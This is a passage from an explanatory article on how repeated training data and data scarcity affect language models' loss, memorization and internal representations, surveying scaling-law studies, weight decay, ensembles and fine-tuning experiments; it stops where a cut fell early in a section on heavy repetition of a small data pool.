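# How Repeated Training Data and Data Scarcity Change a Model's Internal Representations

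## What are repeated data, memorization and internal representations?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words; a token averages about 0.8 English words, according to the research institute Epoch AI. During training, the model receives passages from a large collection of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability in future. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data.

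The standard score is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over all tokens. A lower loss is better. Held-out loss is the same average on text outside the training set. It is the fairer test because a model can lower its loss on the training text by storing that text.

Developers increasingly train models on the same text more than once because good new text is running short. The effect on loss is fairly easy to measure, but the effect inside the network is much harder to see. The model might store individual passages instead of learning general patterns. Its internal representations, the patterns of numbers it uses to process text, might also become harder to tell apart.

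### Epochs and the 20-to-1 rule

An epoch is one full pass over the training set. A model that makes R passes over U unique tokens trains on D = RU tokens, so four epochs over half a billion unique tokens make two billion training tokens. Experimenters can create a shortage of data deliberately. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes a typical method, in which they shuffle the sequences of a corpus, keep the first U tokens, and train on those for R epochs, reshuffling between epochs.

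The best amount of training text for a model depends on its size. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade a larger model against more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They concluded that whenever model size doubles, the number of training tokens should double too. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with the same computing budget as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

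The law that they fitted has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, the middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grow. The split that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation comes out at about 20 tokens per parameter, and a model with that balance is compute-optimal. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, rechecked the figure after noticing that the original parameter counts allow three readings, up to 15.2% apart. The ratio stayed near 20 under all three.

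That formula treats all D tokens as new, even if the model has already seen some of them. A developer with enough computation to train a 100-billion-parameter model, but only 500 billion tokens of suitable text, has a quarter of the two trillion tokens that the formula recommends. This developer is data-constrained, meaning that the limit is unique data rather than computation. The developer can train on the text for about four epochs, or use the spare computation to train a larger model on the same text, which Epoch AI expects to help for a while and then level off.

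Many models in use deliberately depart from the 20-to-1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, places GPT-3 and Gopher at one to two tokens per parameter and LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,900, or some 15 trillion tokens in total. Overtraining uses extra computation during training to produce a smaller model that needs less computation each time it runs. It also uses up text far faster than following the ratio would. "Compute-optimal" is therefore more a reference point for experiments than a description of the models people use.

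### How much text is left

Much of the discussion of data scarcity goes back to an estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), a study from Epoch AI. The study estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It forecasts, with 80% confidence, that developers will fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032. The projected date is 2027 if developers overtrain by a factor of five, and 2025 if they overtrain by a factor of 100.

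"Effective" means that the figure is adjusted for data quality and for repeated training on the same text. An earlier Epoch study, from 2022, estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use all of it by 2024. The estimate was later multiplied by five, after carefully filtered web pages were found to rival or beat books and papers as training material, and by a further two to five, after models were found to tolerate several epochs without much harm. The forecast therefore already assumes that developers will be repeating data for some time before they exhaust the effective stock.

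The period covered by that forecast has now begun. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) still estimates that the stock is 10^14 to 10^15 tokens and that training runs could use all of it before 2030, though it expects images, video and synthetic text (text generated by models) to let training keep growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a far lower figure of about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, with training sets already near that limit. LLaMA-3's 15 trillion tokens already exceed that figure. The two estimates differ in what they count, so averaging them would be a mistake.

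In August 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) still reported that training text was expected to run out within six years. More usefully, it describes scarcity as uneven. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, while English makes up nearly half, and Beijing plans to build national training datasets by 2028. A developer can run short of text in one language or specialist field long before text runs short in general.

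Progress has not visibly stalled either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. However, the test set came from OpenAI's own code, and plotting loss against release date does not show how much unique text each model was trained on or how often that text was repeated. The trend is therefore equally consistent with plentiful data and with scarce data used well.

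Researchers who work on the problem write as if training data are already scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes pretraining, the long first stage of training on bulk text, as entering a regime where computation is abundant and data are not. Chai and Xiong (2026) start *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* from the premise that "pretraining increasingly repeats data".

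### How text comes to be repeated

Extra epochs are the simplest case. The developer decides to go through the whole corpus again, and every document appears equally often.

Perhaps more commonly, developers give extra weight to sources they think are good. To train an open model, *Olmo 3* (2025) sorted web documents by quality and repeated the better ones more often. It compared this with a cruder filter that keeps only the best documents and repeats them evenly to fill the same budget, such as the best half 1.1 times or the best twentieth 11.1 times. Varying the repeats by quality worked better at every setting tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) follows the same scheme, with a separate repeat rate for each of twenty quality tiers. Models trained this way have no single number of epochs, because some of the text is repeated many times and some is used once or never.

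Some duplicates are unintentional. The same licence, news agency story or page footer appears on thousands of sites, and filters that remove exact copies miss versions with a changed date or headline. Developers sometimes use the number of copies to decide how much weight to give a document. *K2-V2* (2025) treats this number as a rough sign of quality, giving a weight of 3 to documents with two to five copies and a weight of 10 to those with more than a thousand. This favours widely copied documents, but a text with a thousand copies still appears far less often than in the raw crawl.

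Stray duplicates also spoil measurements. If the training set contains a copy of a test passage, a model that has memorized the copy will seem to generalize. Chai and Xiong start from a deduplicated corpus and remove any training window that exactly matches a test window. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* mixes samples from a web pool of 240 trillion tokens and a filtered set of 5 trillion, and calculates that almost nothing will appear in both samples. This calculation covers the chance of drawing the same sequence twice, but not copies of a page that are already in the pool.

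An average can hide very uneven repetition. Chai and Xiong give a formula for the case where a fraction f of the training tokens comes from a small subset that the model sees R_sub times, while the rest is fresh:

U = D(1 − f + f/R_sub)

If a model trains on 100 billion tokens and a tenth of them come from a subset that appears 100 times, the dataset has 90.1 billion unique tokens. The model makes only about 1.1 passes over its data on average, but it sees 100 million of those tokens 100 times each. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) examines training runs with this kind of uneven repetition. Adding whole epochs repeats all the data equally, so results from one kind of experiment can't be assumed to apply to the other.

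### Activations, features and superposition

As a model processes a passage, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Just as a list of two numbers marks a point in a plane, a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the network adds their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The best-known support comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for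 "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen". The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", though they grant that this is slightly circular.

If every feature had a dimension to itself, reading them would be easy. Networks appear to hold more features than they have dimensions, and the name for this is superposition. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show what it involves. Place their directions as far apart as they will go, at 120 degrees:

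- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.5, 0.87)
- c = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If only a is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for a and −0.5 for each of the other two. A network can discard the negative readings, which leaves exactly the right answer. If a and b are present together, each at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and a and b each read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the directions cancel, so the activation is (0, 0) and every reading is 0.

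Superposition therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network with five features and two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in a pentagon. Large networks can fit many more features because a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles.

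Entanglement is the overlap between features, so reading or changing one disturbs another. In the example, moving the activation one unit along a lowers the reading of b by half a unit. A shortage of dimensions is one cause. The training text could be another, since training does little to separate the directions of two properties when one rarely appears without the other.

Features are what a network represents, and it computes with them using circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Many known circuits in language models involve an induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it.

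Two common tools for inspecting networks are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they can read some concept from them, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches one feature. In the small example, a good dictionary would hold a, b and c. But if a and b nearly always appeared together, the autoencoder might use a single entry for the pair, because training favors fewer active entries. A researcher reading the dictionary would then find one feature where the network has two.

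### What people mean by memorization

Researchers use "memorization" for at least three things, and arguments about repeated data go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Verbatim reproduction is the most concrete form of memorization. In an extraction test, researchers give the model the opening of a training passage and compare its continuation with the original. If the two match over a long stretch of unusual text, the model has stored the passage in some form.

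A model also memorizes, in a statistical sense, when it fits its training set better than new text, which shows up as a gap between training loss and held-out loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* uses the word this way. It describes how, after enough epochs, a model shifts from generalizing (finding patterns that hold beyond the training set) to memorizing, and held-out loss starts to rise.

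A model can have a lower loss on its training text than on new text without reciting the training text, or the reverse. For example, if a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.3 on its training text and 0.2 on new text, its losses are 1.20 and 1.61. If it generates text by sampling from its own probabilities, the chance that it reproduces a given 50-token training passage exactly is 0.3^50, less than one in 10^26. Another model may recite a software licence that it has seen ten thousand times and still predict new text very well. Chai and Xiong state that they measure held-out loss, not extraction.

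Knowing a fact is different from storing a text. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the fact may have appeared in its training data in a hundred thousand wordings. The model doesn't need to keep any one of them, and the fact helps it predict text outside that data. Using "memorization" for both this and reciting a licence blurs the distinction between storing examples and learning from them. If a fact occurs in only one document, storing the fact is hard to tell apart from storing the document. Repeating the document in training adds no new wording that might help distinguish them.

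### Does scarcity change what is inside?

Researchers do not yet know whether models trained on scarce data have more memorized features, or more entangled ones, than models trained on plentiful data. They also do not know whether such a difference would matter to people who inspect the models.

Repeated data could plausibly change a model's internal representations through memorization. The network can lower its training loss by storing a repeated passage itself. If the stored passage takes up a direction of its own, called a data-point feature, it competes for room with features that many texts share. Features might then overlap more, and a probe for deceptive answers, for example, might respond to a stored passage that has nothing to do with deception. It is equally conceivable that a large network has enough capacity for both, or that memorized text ends up in a few places where it disturbs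 little else.

There is little direct evidence of how data scarcity changes a model's internal representations, because few researchers have trained a data-constrained and a compute-optimal language model side by side and compared their internals. Most claims about the difference are inferred from one of two related kinds of evidence. Chai and Xiong measured the loss of data-constrained models, which cannot show how features are arranged inside a network. Elhage and colleagues examined the internals of tiny networks trained on plentiful synthetic data, and they call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

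## How many times can a model reread the same text with profit?

When a developer repeats the whole training set, the second pass lowers held-out loss nearly as much as new text would. At the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token falls to half the value of a new one after roughly five passes. Models trained on much more text per parameter can go through about ten passes before they reach that point, and some changes to the training method raise the number further.

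These results were measured on data-constrained models, often compared with a matching model trained on fresh text. They concern loss, though, and mostly come from models with two billion parameters or fewer. Repeating a small part of the data many times produces a different pattern.

### The four-epoch rule

The usual rule of thumb comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, they reported that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that the returns then decay. Their formula keeps the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues but replaces the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number:

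D_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))]

The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses value. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a fitted value of about 15.4. With that value, four epochs over a dataset count as 3.7 datasets of new text, 16 epochs count as 10.6, and no number of epochs can count as more than 16.4.

The formula describes only the range in which repetition still helps. Muennighoff and colleagues saw models overfit, meaning that held-out loss rose while training loss kept falling. They removed most of those runs before fitting the formula, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Muennighoff and colleagues also used the same value of R* for datasets of every size, which later work has found to be wrong.

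### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong compare every repeated run with two models of the same size, each trained for only one epoch. The data-matched model trains on the same U unique tokens, so the comparison shows whether training past the first epoch helped. The compute-matched model trains on D = RU new tokens, which shows what the developer lost by not having more text.

To put a value on repetition, they find U_eq, the amount of new text on which a model would reach the same loss in one pass. The value of a repeated token is then

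η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

If η is 1, repeated tokens are as good as new ones. If it is 0, the extra epochs didn't help, and if it is negative, they made the model worse.

For example, a model with 59 million parameters that read 25 billion tokens twice reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. (Bits per byte is the loss in binary digits divided by the length of the text in bytes, where a byte is roughly one English character.) A model that read 50 billion new tokens once reached 1.0296. Chai and Xiong estimate that 46.2 billion new tokens would have matched the repeated run. The second pass over 25 billion tokens was therefore worth 21.2 billion new ones, so η is 21.2/25, or 0.85. Values of η for a second epoch are imprecise, though, because more data hardly lowers the loss at this point, and a shift of 0.002 in the measured loss could put η anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

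The main experiment covers five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs of web text. At every number of tokens per parameter, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. By eight epochs, the average repeated token was still worth about 0.65 of a new one at 300 tokens per parameter, but had zero or negative value at 5. Model size made little difference at a given number of tokens per parameter.

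The critical epoch count, R_c, is the number of epochs at which η falls to one half:

R_c ≈ 2.7(D/N)^0.24

This gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. Since η is an average over all the repeats, the last epoch before R_c already helps less than new text half as long would. A developer with no more text to buy still has reason to continue as long as held-out loss falls.

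Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts the same halfway point at about 25 epochs, which is a large difference. They excluded overfitted runs, which probably explains some of it. Another likely cause is that Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. Later experiments show that weight decay makes repetition much less harmful.

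### What repetition costs

The cost of repetition is the excess loss, the gap between a repeated run and the compute-matched run on new text. Across the whole experiment it follows one quantity, z:

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1)N/U

N is the total number of parameters, including the embeddings that turn tokens into lists of numbers. z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The penalty for repetition therefore grows when the model sees each token more often or has less unique text for its size. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling z roughly doubles the penalty.

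Take a model with 300 million parameters and a budget of 6 billion training tokens, or 20 per parameter. The developer can fill that budget in several ways:

| Epochs | Unique tokens | z | Excess loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1.5 billion | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.5 billion | 6.6 | 0.15 |

Chai and Xiong lowered the loss of a 252-million-parameter model by 0.088 when they trained it on 4 billion new tokens instead of 1 billion. Training for four epochs raises the loss by about a seventh of that amount, and training for twelve raises it by well over the full amount. The increase is steep because the training budget is fixed, so each additional epoch adds a repeat and also reduces the amount of unique text. As a result, z grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs.

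Repetition also stops helping sooner on predictable text, such as code, than on prose. In an experiment with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, every model did better after twelve epochs of web text than after one. With code, every model did worse after twelve epochs than after one, by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte. A single limit on epochs for a mixed training set will therefore be too high for some sources and too low for others.

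Varying how the text is split into tokens can reduce the harm from repetition. When Chai and Xiong varied the split at random on each pass, so that the model saw the same characters as different tokens, loss rose by 0.054 between 4 and 16 epochs instead of 0.218. At four epochs or fewer, random splitting made the loss slightly worse.

### Do larger models tolerate fewer epochs?

Published answers conflict, mainly because researchers hold different things fixed as the model grows. Xue and colleagues (2023) kept the dataset the same and found that larger models degraded more. Other researchers gave larger models more data and found little difference, or even the reverse. Chai and Xiong ran all three kinds of experiment:

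| What stays fixed as the model grows | What happens to z | Result on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Rises almost in proportion to model size | The best number of epochs falls from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Falls slightly | The best number of epochs stays between 3.7 and 4.4, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
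| Training tokens per parameter (20), half of them from text seen eight times | Falls slightly | Excess loss falls from 0.032 at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion |

In the last two rows, z falls slightly because embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model. Larger models tolerate fewer epochs of the same dataset, but a developer who scales the dataset with the model can keep roughly the same number of epochs. Only the top row applies to a developer who has run out of text.

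Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found the same trend with specialist text. They used a fixed corpus of 100 million tokens, mixed in generic web text as a fifth of the training data, and varied the number of passes. On a corpus of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 in all twelve paired comparisons, with half as much training. On two other corpora, training a 520-million-parameter model with the number of passes that worked best at 80 million raised the loss by 0.85 and 2.49 nats (natural-log units) per token.

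The direction of the trend carries over better than the exact numbers. Chai and Xiong summarize their best epoch counts for a fixed dataset as 4.5(U/N)^0.51, which would put the optimum for that 520-million-parameter model at about two passes, not eight. The generic text in the mixture and differences in the training recipe could both contribute to this gap.

### When repetition does harm

A formula that only discounts repeated tokens can't describe cases where repetition makes a model worse. It counts each repeated token as some fraction of a new one, and the fraction can't fall below zero. The worst it can predict is that extra epochs leave the loss where it was after one epoch.

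Training repeatedly on the same text can leave a model worse off than training on it once. For 80 of their repeated runs, Chai and Xiong also trained a model of the same size for one pass over the same unique text. In 21 of the 80, the repeated model had the higher loss, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte. Fitting a discount formula to such runs also makes its predictions for new text less accurate. To match the steep rise in loss, the fit has to exaggerate how strongly loss depends on the amount of data, giving an exponent of 1.04 instead of the 0.19 obtained from the one-epoch runs alone. It then predicts a loss of 1.79 for a small model trained on fresh data, whose measured loss is 1.28.

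Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, solve this by giving repeated tokens full credit and charging for them separately. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

The first three terms are the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, equal to the same z multiplied by a constant, P. As the number of epochs grows, the data term at first falls faster than the penalty rises, but later the penalty rises faster, so held-out loss falls and then climbs. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Using more flexible versions of the law, they found that each additional epoch does more damage than the one before. The additive law also fits Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs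 better than their own formula does, once the heavily repeated runs are added back.

The choice of formula affects how a developer should spend computation. Lovelace and colleagues took 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, worked out the best model under each of three laws, and trained all three models. They compared perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

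| Treatment of repeated tokens | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Discounted | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Full credit plus a penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, training a smaller model for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants for fresh data, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments instead of from their own. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs. Refitting them raises this to 99%, and the two analyses then agree.

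Chai and Xiong find that, with unique text fixed, the best model size and number of epochs should grow together until loss stops improving. For half a billion unique tokens, this happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and any further computation makes the loss worse within the range they tested. But that range stops at five training tokens per parameter, and the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table was trained on less than one. The apparent conflict with the earlier findings disappears if a much larger model, trained briefly, can still lower the loss after moderately sized models have reached their limit.

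### Why larger datasets stand more rereading

Yan and colleagues study the question mathematically in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a noisy number from a weighted sum of inputs. They ask how many times as large a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match R passes over the original, and call this ratio the effective reuse rate.

They prove that for a small number of epochs the rate is almost exactly R, so each pass is about as good as new data. With more epochs, the rate levels off at a ceiling that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. This is because a single pass at a constant learning rate leaves more error than the data make necessary, by a factor that also grows with that logarithm. Further passes remove this excess, but the remaining error comes from noise in the particular examples drawn, which rereading them can't average away.

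A logarithm grows so slowly that going from a million examples to a trillion only doubles it. The ceiling on useful repetition rises faster, as a power of dataset size, when a few properties of the data are very common and most are rare, as with words. Yan and colleagues also trained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens and found that the point at which repetition stopped helping grew with the logarithm of dataset size.

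The theory supports Chai and Xiong's finding that a model of a given size can benefit from more passes over a larger dataset. It explains less about overfitting, because the proof assumes that the dataset grows while the number of parameters stays fixed, and that every run uses the best learning rate. Under those assumptions, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. The logarithm also depends on keeping the learning rate constant during training. Yan and colleagues note that if the rate decays, as it usually does in language-model training, the ceiling can't exceed a constant that depends on the data's geometry. Their language-model results are therefore better evidence for the practical claim than the theorem.

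### How far can better training move the limit?

The limits above depend heavily on how developers train the model. Kim and colleagues studied how to train on 200 million tokens of web text when computation is unlimited. Under the standard recipe, with a weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs or too many parameters raised held-out loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each.

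Much stronger weight decay fixed this, and loss then fell steadily with model size. The best values for the larger models were about 30 times the standard one. The best epoch counts were 16 for models of 150 and 300 million parameters and 8 for models of 600 million and 1.4 billion. For the largest model, eight epochs give a z of 49. Chai and Xiong's formula, which describes training with no weight decay, would put the penalty at about 1.3 bits per byte, more than the total loss of most of the models in their fixed-dataset experiments. Yet this was the best setting Kim and colleagues found for a model of that size, and the model beat the three smaller ones. The form of the law may well hold more widely, but its constants are clearly specific to one training recipe.

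Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty P by about 70%. It also raised the loss of models trained on their text only once, so strong weight decay helps only when data are scarce relative to computation. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings performed equally well at around 3 × 10^18 operations. At three times that much computation, perplexity was 20.34 with strong weight decay and 23.13 with the standard amount.

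Kim and colleagues gained even more from ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models. Their best standard model had a loss of 3.75. They estimate that the loss would approach 3.43 for a single model with tuned weight decay as its size increased, and 3.17 for an ensemble as both the number of models and their size increased. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach 3.17. These estimates extrapolate to infinite computation, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was already equivalent to 3.75 times as much data.

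To explain why ensembles help, Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in which several different features would each be enough to classify most examples. A single network tends to learn one of these features and neglect the others, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Consistent with this, the members of the best ensembles trained for longer and with less weight decay than the best single model, and so overfitted more. If the theory applies to language models, a single network trained on scarce text misses general features that it could have learned from that text. Kim and colleagues did not look for those features inside the networks, so this remains an inference from loss and theory.

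An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight models and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of its size.

### Spacing the repeats

The timing of repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same text for the same number of passes but varied the order. Reading each portion several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Reshuffling the portions within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01.

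Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, propose that developers repeat a passage only once the model has largely forgotten it, because the model has little left to learn from the passage before then. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of new web text and, at several points, measured its loss on passages it had read earlier. The model's advantage on these passages over unseen text was greatest about 0.15 billion tokens after reading and mostly disappeared between 1 and 5 billion. The pattern was the same early and late in training.

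Zuo and colleagues then trained models on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematical text, mixed with various amounts of web text to space out the repeats. Accuracy on a maths test peaked after about 30 epochs when each epoch contained 0.85 billion tokens in total, after 125 epochs at 0.95 billion, and after 175 at 1.6 billion, all far more than four epochs. Some runs improved again after declining, which the researchers suggest could be related to grokking.

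Spacing probably doesn't explain most of this. As Zuo and colleagues acknowledge, adding 0.05 billion tokens of web text barely changed the interval between repeats but greatly improved the results. Raising the total from 0.85 to 0.95 billion tokens then quadrupled the best number of epochs, even though the interval at both sizes was shorter than the time the model took to forget. Variety seems the more likely cause. The experiment used one small model and one subject, and it measured accuracy instead of loss, so its 175 epochs shouldn't be compared with Chai and Xiong's five.

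Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, give stronger evidence that variety helps. They had 4 million tokens of specialist text, such as maths or code, and a total budget of 4 billion tokens. Mixing generic web text into the final stage, when the model was learning the specialist text, lowered its loss on new specialist text. The gain was equivalent to having up to 2.06 times as much specialist data. This is surprising because the mixture is less like the test text than specialist text alone. It is also an easy remedy for developers who are short of only one kind of text.

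### The exception in reasoning fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is a later stage of training that uses example answers. Repeating these examples can keep helping well after the model has memorized them.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long, step-by-step solutions written by other models. They fixed training at 51,200 updates of one example each and varied the split between new examples and repeats. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column is the share of training tokens that the larger model, Olmo3-7B, predicted correctly.

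| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Olmo3-7B training tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the test, after training on 400 examples for 128 epochs than after training on 51,200 examples for one epoch. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for the single epoch, so the comparison, if anything, favored the larger dataset. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model had memorized its examples. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at eight epochs and then lost most of its gain.

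Held-out loss was misleading throughout, rising substantially with more epochs while test accuracy improved. The most accurate models were badly overfitted by the standards of pretraining.

A good part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, but 89% after 32 epochs. Surprisingly, training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes better. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the base model could already do much of the reasoning and that repetition made it use that ability reliably, but they leave the cause as an open problem.

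New examples can still be useful. With solutions from a strong teacher model, quadrupling the budget raised the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55.0% to 66.6%. But for a fixed amount of training, repeating examples was the better use of the first several epochs.

It also doesn't extend to fine-tuning in general. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), new examples lowered held-out loss but further passes over the same examples didn't, and models overfit after about two epochs. Repetition also damaged other abilities. On one customer-support task, Qwen3-8B followed instructions correctly 78% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after two epochs and 34% after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues found less forgetting with repeats than with more examples, but they measured forgetting with multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, which a model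 can answer without following detailed instructions. Held-out loss rose with repetition in both studies, so they disagree mainly about how repetition affects abilities that loss doesn't track.

### What loss leaves open about the network

Two models can reach the same loss in very different ways. Kim and colleagues' compressed 300-million-parameter model had the same loss as an ensemble of four separate networks of that size. We can't tell from the loss how the single network fits its features into a quarter of the parameters.

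Averages also hide how a penalty is spread across the text. The four-epoch model in the worked example has an average penalty of 0.012 bits per byte. It might be slightly worse on all text, or it might be 0.12 worse on a tenth of the text, perhaps the passages about rare subjects, and no worse on the rest. The average is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a researcher looking for damaged features.

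The gap between a model's loss on training text and its loss on new text can also be a misleading measure of memorization. When Chai and Xiong trained a 511-million-parameter model on each portion of text eight times in a row, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte, but loss on new text rose. A smaller gap would normally suggest less memorization and better generalization. Here, the model had probably forgotten much of the earlier text by the end of training, so old and new text had become about equally hard for it to predict.

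The formula for z is consistent with two explanations. The network may be storing individual passages, since more parameters per unique token give it more room to store each one and more epochs give it more chances to do so. Or it may be fitting the quirks of its training text through tiny changes to all its parameters, without giving any passage a direction of its own. The effect of strong weight decay also has two possible explanations. Weight decay could reduce the penalty by preventing the network from storing passages, or by making stored passages interfere less with everything else. A probe or a sparse autoencoder might give quite different results in those two cases.

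## What does heavy repetition of a few documents damage inside a language model?

Repeating a small part of the training text many times damages a language model's ability to copy from earlier in a passage much more than it damages its predictions in general. It also weakens induction heads, the components that do much of this copying. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* by comparing language models trained with and without repeated text.

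This is a direct measurement inside language models, which is rare on this subject. But the models weren't data-constrained in the usual sense, because most of their training text was new. The cause of the damage is still uncertain, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on newer models.

### A small pool, repeated many times

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of those tokens came from text used only once. For the other 10%, the researchers drew a small pool at random from the same collection of text and repeated it until it filled that share. The pool could be 1 billion tokens repeated 10 times, for example, or 10 million repeated 1,000 times. The test text contained none of the repeated passages.

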